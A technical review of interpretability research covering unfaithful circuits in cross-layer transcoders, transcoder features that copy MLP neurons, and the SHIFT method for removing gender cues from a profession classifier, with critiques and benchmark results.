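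Olah also notes that a transcoder can go wrong in only limited ways, because it has to reproduce the model's state one layer at a time. Cross-layer transcoders can go wrong in more ways, since an early feature can write directly to much later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) demonstrates the problem in a small Boolean model with a known circuit.

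The model receives four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1, and determines whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer checks each pair, using ReLU(a − b − 1) and three similar neurons. The second layer adds the four results and subtracts 1, so it outputs 1 only if both pairs differ. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features act as a lookup table, detecting combinations of inputs and writing the final answer into the second layer's output. The resulting graph shows the inputs leading separately to the intermediate results and to the answer, whereas in the real model the answer depends on the intermediate results. A per-layer transcoder recovered both steps in the right order.

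The usual sparsity penalty favors the shortcut because it depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. Concatenating two decoder vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length √2, about 1.4, while the lengths for two separate features add up to 2. The penalty is therefore lower when an active feature also writes to another layer than when a second feature activates there.

One objection is that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, which someone could test in the toy model by trying values other than 1 and −1. The model's creators agree that this test would be useful, but they consider faithfulness a stronger requirement than correct prediction. For example, repeated addition and long multiplication always give the same product, but a description of one is a wrong description of the other. Another objection is that a one-step circuit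 is acceptable because a single layer can compute this function. The creators reply that this model uses two steps, and that the circuit is meant to show how the model works. Their reply is convincing if the aim is to find out whether a model works through intermediate results or looks up its answers.

The creators suggested penalizing a feature separately for each layer it writes to. One researcher tried this with cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 and found that it made little difference to how active features were distributed across layers.

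Language models show signs of the same problem. In Gemma-2-2B, cross-layer graphs attribute nearly all of the output to features in the first two layers, while per-layer graphs spread it over the whole model. The two kinds of graph also differ on how the model completes a list of verbs in the MIT software licence with "sell". The per-layer graph includes general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing them changes the answer to "selling". The cross-layer graph has no counterpart to these features and suggests memorisation. Nobody knows the true circuit, so the per-layer graph could be the wrong one, although the intervention is evidence for it.

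### Features that copy neurons

Arora and colleagues found that circuits of MLP neurons can be about as small as circuits of SAE features. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many transcoder features are close copies of such neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of a single MLP neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. Neuron features are a minority of features, but they account for over half of the feature activations in late layers. They are much rarer in early layers.

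The neuron features also account for most of the agreement with the MLP's derivatives. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron features alone gave the same similarity, while all the other features together gave about 0.05. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In transcoders with about a million features, roughly 90% of the neuron features had a close match in the other transcoder, compared with about 1% of the rest. A feature that depends on the transcoder's starting weights is unlikely to be part of the model's mechanism.

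The Jacobian comparison somewhat favors copied neurons. The MLP's Jacobian is a sum of terms that each belong to one neuron, so a copied neuron is sure to match part of it. A real concept spread over many neurons would match less well, for the reason Olah gives. The comparison also covers only derivatives, which describe small changes, not larger interventions.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then built a replacement for the MLP from its own neurons, keeping only the most active ones at each token and applying a learned linear map to the result. It reproduced the original model's next-token probabilities better than transcoders did, as measured by KL divergence, even though its reconstruction error was much larger. They trained the map partly on KL divergence, which helps it on that measure. But adding further learned terms reduced the reconstruction error without improving the predictions, so some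 of the error evidently doesn't affect what the model predicts.

Reconstruction error is a poor measure of circuit quality. It does not capture whether the missing part lies in directions that later layers use, so a replacement with a larger error can give better predictions. The Boolean model shows that a replacement can have zero error and still compute its output by the wrong steps. Researchers therefore need to measure a replacement's predictions and its response to interventions separately.

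Transcoders still find some things that single neurons miss. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the best transcoder feature and the best neuron, then checked whether the text that most activated each one contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the features and almost none of the neurons. Gemma 3 4B also had no single neuron for the color red, but some transcoder features combined two to four neurons to represent red cleanly. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents such concepts. Common phrases recur in the training data, so a transcoder might learn features for them the same way it learned one for Olah's repeated input.

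## Testing a circuit by using it to edit a classifier

Faithfulness and completeness scores compare a circuit with the model it came from, but they do not test the labels people give to its features. If someone mislabels a gender feature as "medical vocabulary", both scores stay the same. A practical task can expose the mistake, because a person who uses the labels to decide which features to remove will choose the wrong ones. The task also allows a comparison with methods that use no circuit.

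*Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, a post by one of the creators of SHIFT, argues for tests of this kind. Its main example of an illusory finding is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) showed that these maps looked just as convincing for networks with random weights. The post recommends tasks whose goals are defined without reference to interpretability, and a "fair fight" against other methods that get the same data and access. For example, a technique that uses honesty-related data to make a model more honest should be compared with fine-tuning on that data and with telling the model to be honest.

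### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) for classifiers that rely on a cue they should ignore. It has four steps:

1. Find the feature circuit that explains the classifier's accuracy on its training data.
2. Inspect each feature in the circuit and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the features judged irrelevant.
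4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still ablated.

They tested it on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly and the data didn't show which one the classifier was meant to learn. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. The classifier was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of a model's activations. Here the activations came from layer 4 of Pythia-70M and were averaged over all the tokens in a biography.

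The circuit contained 67 features. To interpret each one, the researchers looked at the passages in a large general text corpus that activated it most, and at the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women, and set those 55 to zero. They used no labelled data beyond the biased training set.

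The table gives accuracies on the balanced test set, in percent. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female, so a classifier that ignores gender scores about 50. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
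| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The oracle is a classifier trained on balanced data with the correct profession labels, so it shows what is possible with data unavailable to SHIFT. A skyline makes the same kind of edit as SHIFT but has an unfair advantage, because it uses the gender labels in the balanced data to choose what to ablate. The feature skyline ablates the 55 circuit features that contribute most to gender accuracy, and the neuron skyline does the same with 55 neurons. The concept bottleneck is a rival method that uses the same data as SHIFT. Its probe's only inputs are measures of how closely the model's representation of a biography matches various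 concept vectors.

The original classifier had mostly learned gender. Its scores imply that it was right about 99% of the time on male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of the time on female professors and male nurses. After SHIFT and retraining, the figures were about 95% and 91%.

On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers judged 43 of the circuit's 46 features irrelevant. Ablating those 43 reduced gender accuracy to 51.5% but also damaged the classifier, leaving worst-group accuracy at 50.0%, well below the concept bottleneck's 86.7%. The larger model therefore needed the optional fourth step, retraining, which raised worst-group accuracy to 92.9%, close to the oracle's 93.1%.

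### Which parts of the circuit the edit tests

SHIFT tests whether the circuit contains the right features. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen SAE features left the accuracies almost unchanged, so the improvement does not come from ablation in general. The neuron skyline did much worse than SHIFT because the neurons that contributed most to gender accuracy were also useful for identifying professions. As in the agreement tests, these neurons were not inside the MLP, and neurons from there might do better.

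The test of the labels is weaker than it looks. Marks and colleagues conclude that their judgements were highly informative because SHIFT without retraining matches the feature skyline. But SHIFT and the skyline each ablate 55 of the same 67 features, so they must share at least 43, which guarantees much of the agreement. Ablating 55 features drawn at random from the circuit would be a better control. Still, SHIFT's worst-group accuracy is 13 points higher than the skyline's, so the features on which they differ, at most 12 in each set, do matter.

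SHIFT does not test the circuit's edges, because the edit requires only a list of influential features. It also leaves the reconstruction errors in place, and these may contain information about gender. A gender accuracy of 54% means that the classifier's answers hardly depend on gender, but the activations could still contain that information. Retraining the classifier is a stricter check, because gender predicts the label as well as profession does in the training data. The new classifier could have gone back to using gender if the errors or the remaining features still carried a strong signal, but its gender accuracy fell to 52%. A weaker signal could remain, since a probe with two perfect cues may rely mainly on the one that is easier to read. Training a second probe to predict gender from the edited activations would measure how much gender information is left.

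### The comparison with deleting words

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that the task is too simple to validate the method. Ten of the 55 ablated features belong to the SAE on the embeddings, where the model has not yet combined a token with its context. Ablating only those ten gave 85.6% profession accuracy and 72.3% worst-group accuracy, almost as good as ablating all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. Features that respond to individual words, such as "she", are therefore enough for most of the improvement.

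The post then shows that the task does not require SAEs. With pronouns and gendered honorifics deleted from the biographies, a linear probe on layer 1 of Pythia-70M reached 93.7% for profession and 89.2% for the worst group, compared with 93.1% and 89.0% for SHIFT with retraining. The same procedure at layer 4, where SHIFT's classifier was, reached only 86.5%. A probe trained directly on a different model's embeddings reached 92.7% after the same deletions. A classifier can evidently do this task with little more than a record of which words a biography contains.

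A reply in the comments accepts this result but distinguishes whether SHIFT works as intended from whether it beats the alternatives. SHIFT could have failed if the ablations had left enough gender information for the classifier to relearn the same bias, but the experiment showed that this did not happen. However, word deletion does as well as SHIFT.

The commenter doubts that SHIFT can be assumed to work on other tasks where word deletion would obviously fail. If SHIFT succeeds on the biographies only because it amounts to deleting gendered words, it may fail wherever word deletion fails. The results without embedding features count as "very weak evidence" that it would work more generally. *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* raises the same concern, that SHIFT may be "fancy token deletion" until someone finds a task where it succeeds and deletion doesn't.

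One advantage of SHIFT over the baseline is that someone inspecting a circuit could discover an unsuspected bias, whereas deleting gendered words requires already knowing that gender is the problem. The experiment did not test this, because the researchers had created the link between gender and profession themselves. A proper test would hide the bias from the person who judges the features.

This advantage matters because ordinary methods can deal with many biases once someone has noticed them. The same author's follow-up post, *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, argues that standard machine learning works better for problems that are easy to detect from a model's behaviour. The bias in the biographies is easy to detect with a balanced test set, so SHIFT is more relevant where nobody has such a set.

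### Automated versions and harder tasks

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic measure of SAE quality. They rank each feature by its direct effect on the probe:

score = (feature's decoder vector · probe's weights) × (mean activation on one class − mean activation on the other)

If the dot product is 0.5 and the feature's mean activation is 3 on biographies of nurses and 1 on the rest, the score is 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then replaces the human judge. Its ratings agreed only moderately with the researchers', with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A faster variant picks features with a probe instead of the judge, but training the probe requires labels for the unwanted concept.

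The final score is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves:

S = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − original accuracy)

The original SHIFT experiment, without retraining, would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86.

This version of the task can be done without a circuit. On the professor and nurse task in Pythia-70M, ablating features from a single TopK SAE at layer 4 gave 90% profession accuracy, compared with 88% for the original setup, which used SAEs throughout the model. Earlier in the same set of experiments, ablating embedding features alone gave 86%. Good results on this task are therefore poor evidence for any claim about how features in different layers interact.

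Karvonen and colleagues also tried other pairs of concepts. For architects and journalists in Pythia-70M, removing gender raised profession accuracy from 63% to 88%. On Gemma-2-2B, the probes relied mainly on profession, so the researchers removed profession to improve gender classification. Gender accuracy rose from 64% to 83% for professors and nurses and from 69% to 94% for architects and journalists. These are the best results from any SAE they tried, so a typical SAE would do worse. Removing profession is probably a harder test than removing gender, because no short list of words accounts for most of what a biography reveals about someone's job.

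They also ran a test on Amazon reviews, where the two concepts are the product category and whether the review is positive. They used only Gemma-2-2B, because probes on Pythia-70M identified the category poorly, and report that their main findings held there too. The commenter who replied to the word-deletion critique suggested using this task to compare SHIFT with word deletion, but the original study did not include that comparison.

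*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) made the automated test one of eight measures in a standard benchmark, under the name Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR). SCR sets the chosen features to zero instead of steering them. This is a stricter test because zeroing removes a concept only if the chosen set includes all the features that carry it, whereas strongly steering a few important features can change a model's behaviour even when many others represent the same concept. Among the seven SAE designs compared, Matryoshka SAEs, a recent variant, scored best on SCR despite doing slightly worse on the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity. *SAEBench* also reports that methods without SAEs do better on several of the benchmark's tasks.

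Other papers have also used SCR to compare SAEs, and *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied it to the same biographies. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, concludes that nobody should use SCR for this purpose. On a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, the average score was 0.174 when ablating 10 features and 0.351 when ablating 500. When Chanin trained new SAEs and scored them at intervals, the 500-feature score fell as training continued, and the 10-feature score fell for two of four SAEs. On synthetic data, where the true features are known, SCR with many ablated features was negatively correlated with how well an SAE had recovered the true features.

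This conflicts with Karvonen and colleagues' earlier finding that scores improved with training on average. Chanin's audit examined only the automated score, not SHIFT with a person choosing the features, so it does not undermine the original SHIFT result. But it does mean that a high SCR score is little reason to trust the features in a circuit.

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to ablate unwanted concepts during fine-tuning. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published comparison of SHIFT with word deletion on a task where deleting words should fail. The word-deletion critique also called for tests on concepts that matter for safety, such as separating correctness from sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) in the reward models used to train language models. It reported no known work of this kind at the time, and suggested using SHIFT to build a better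 deception detector, since that classifier would have to rely on more than individual words.
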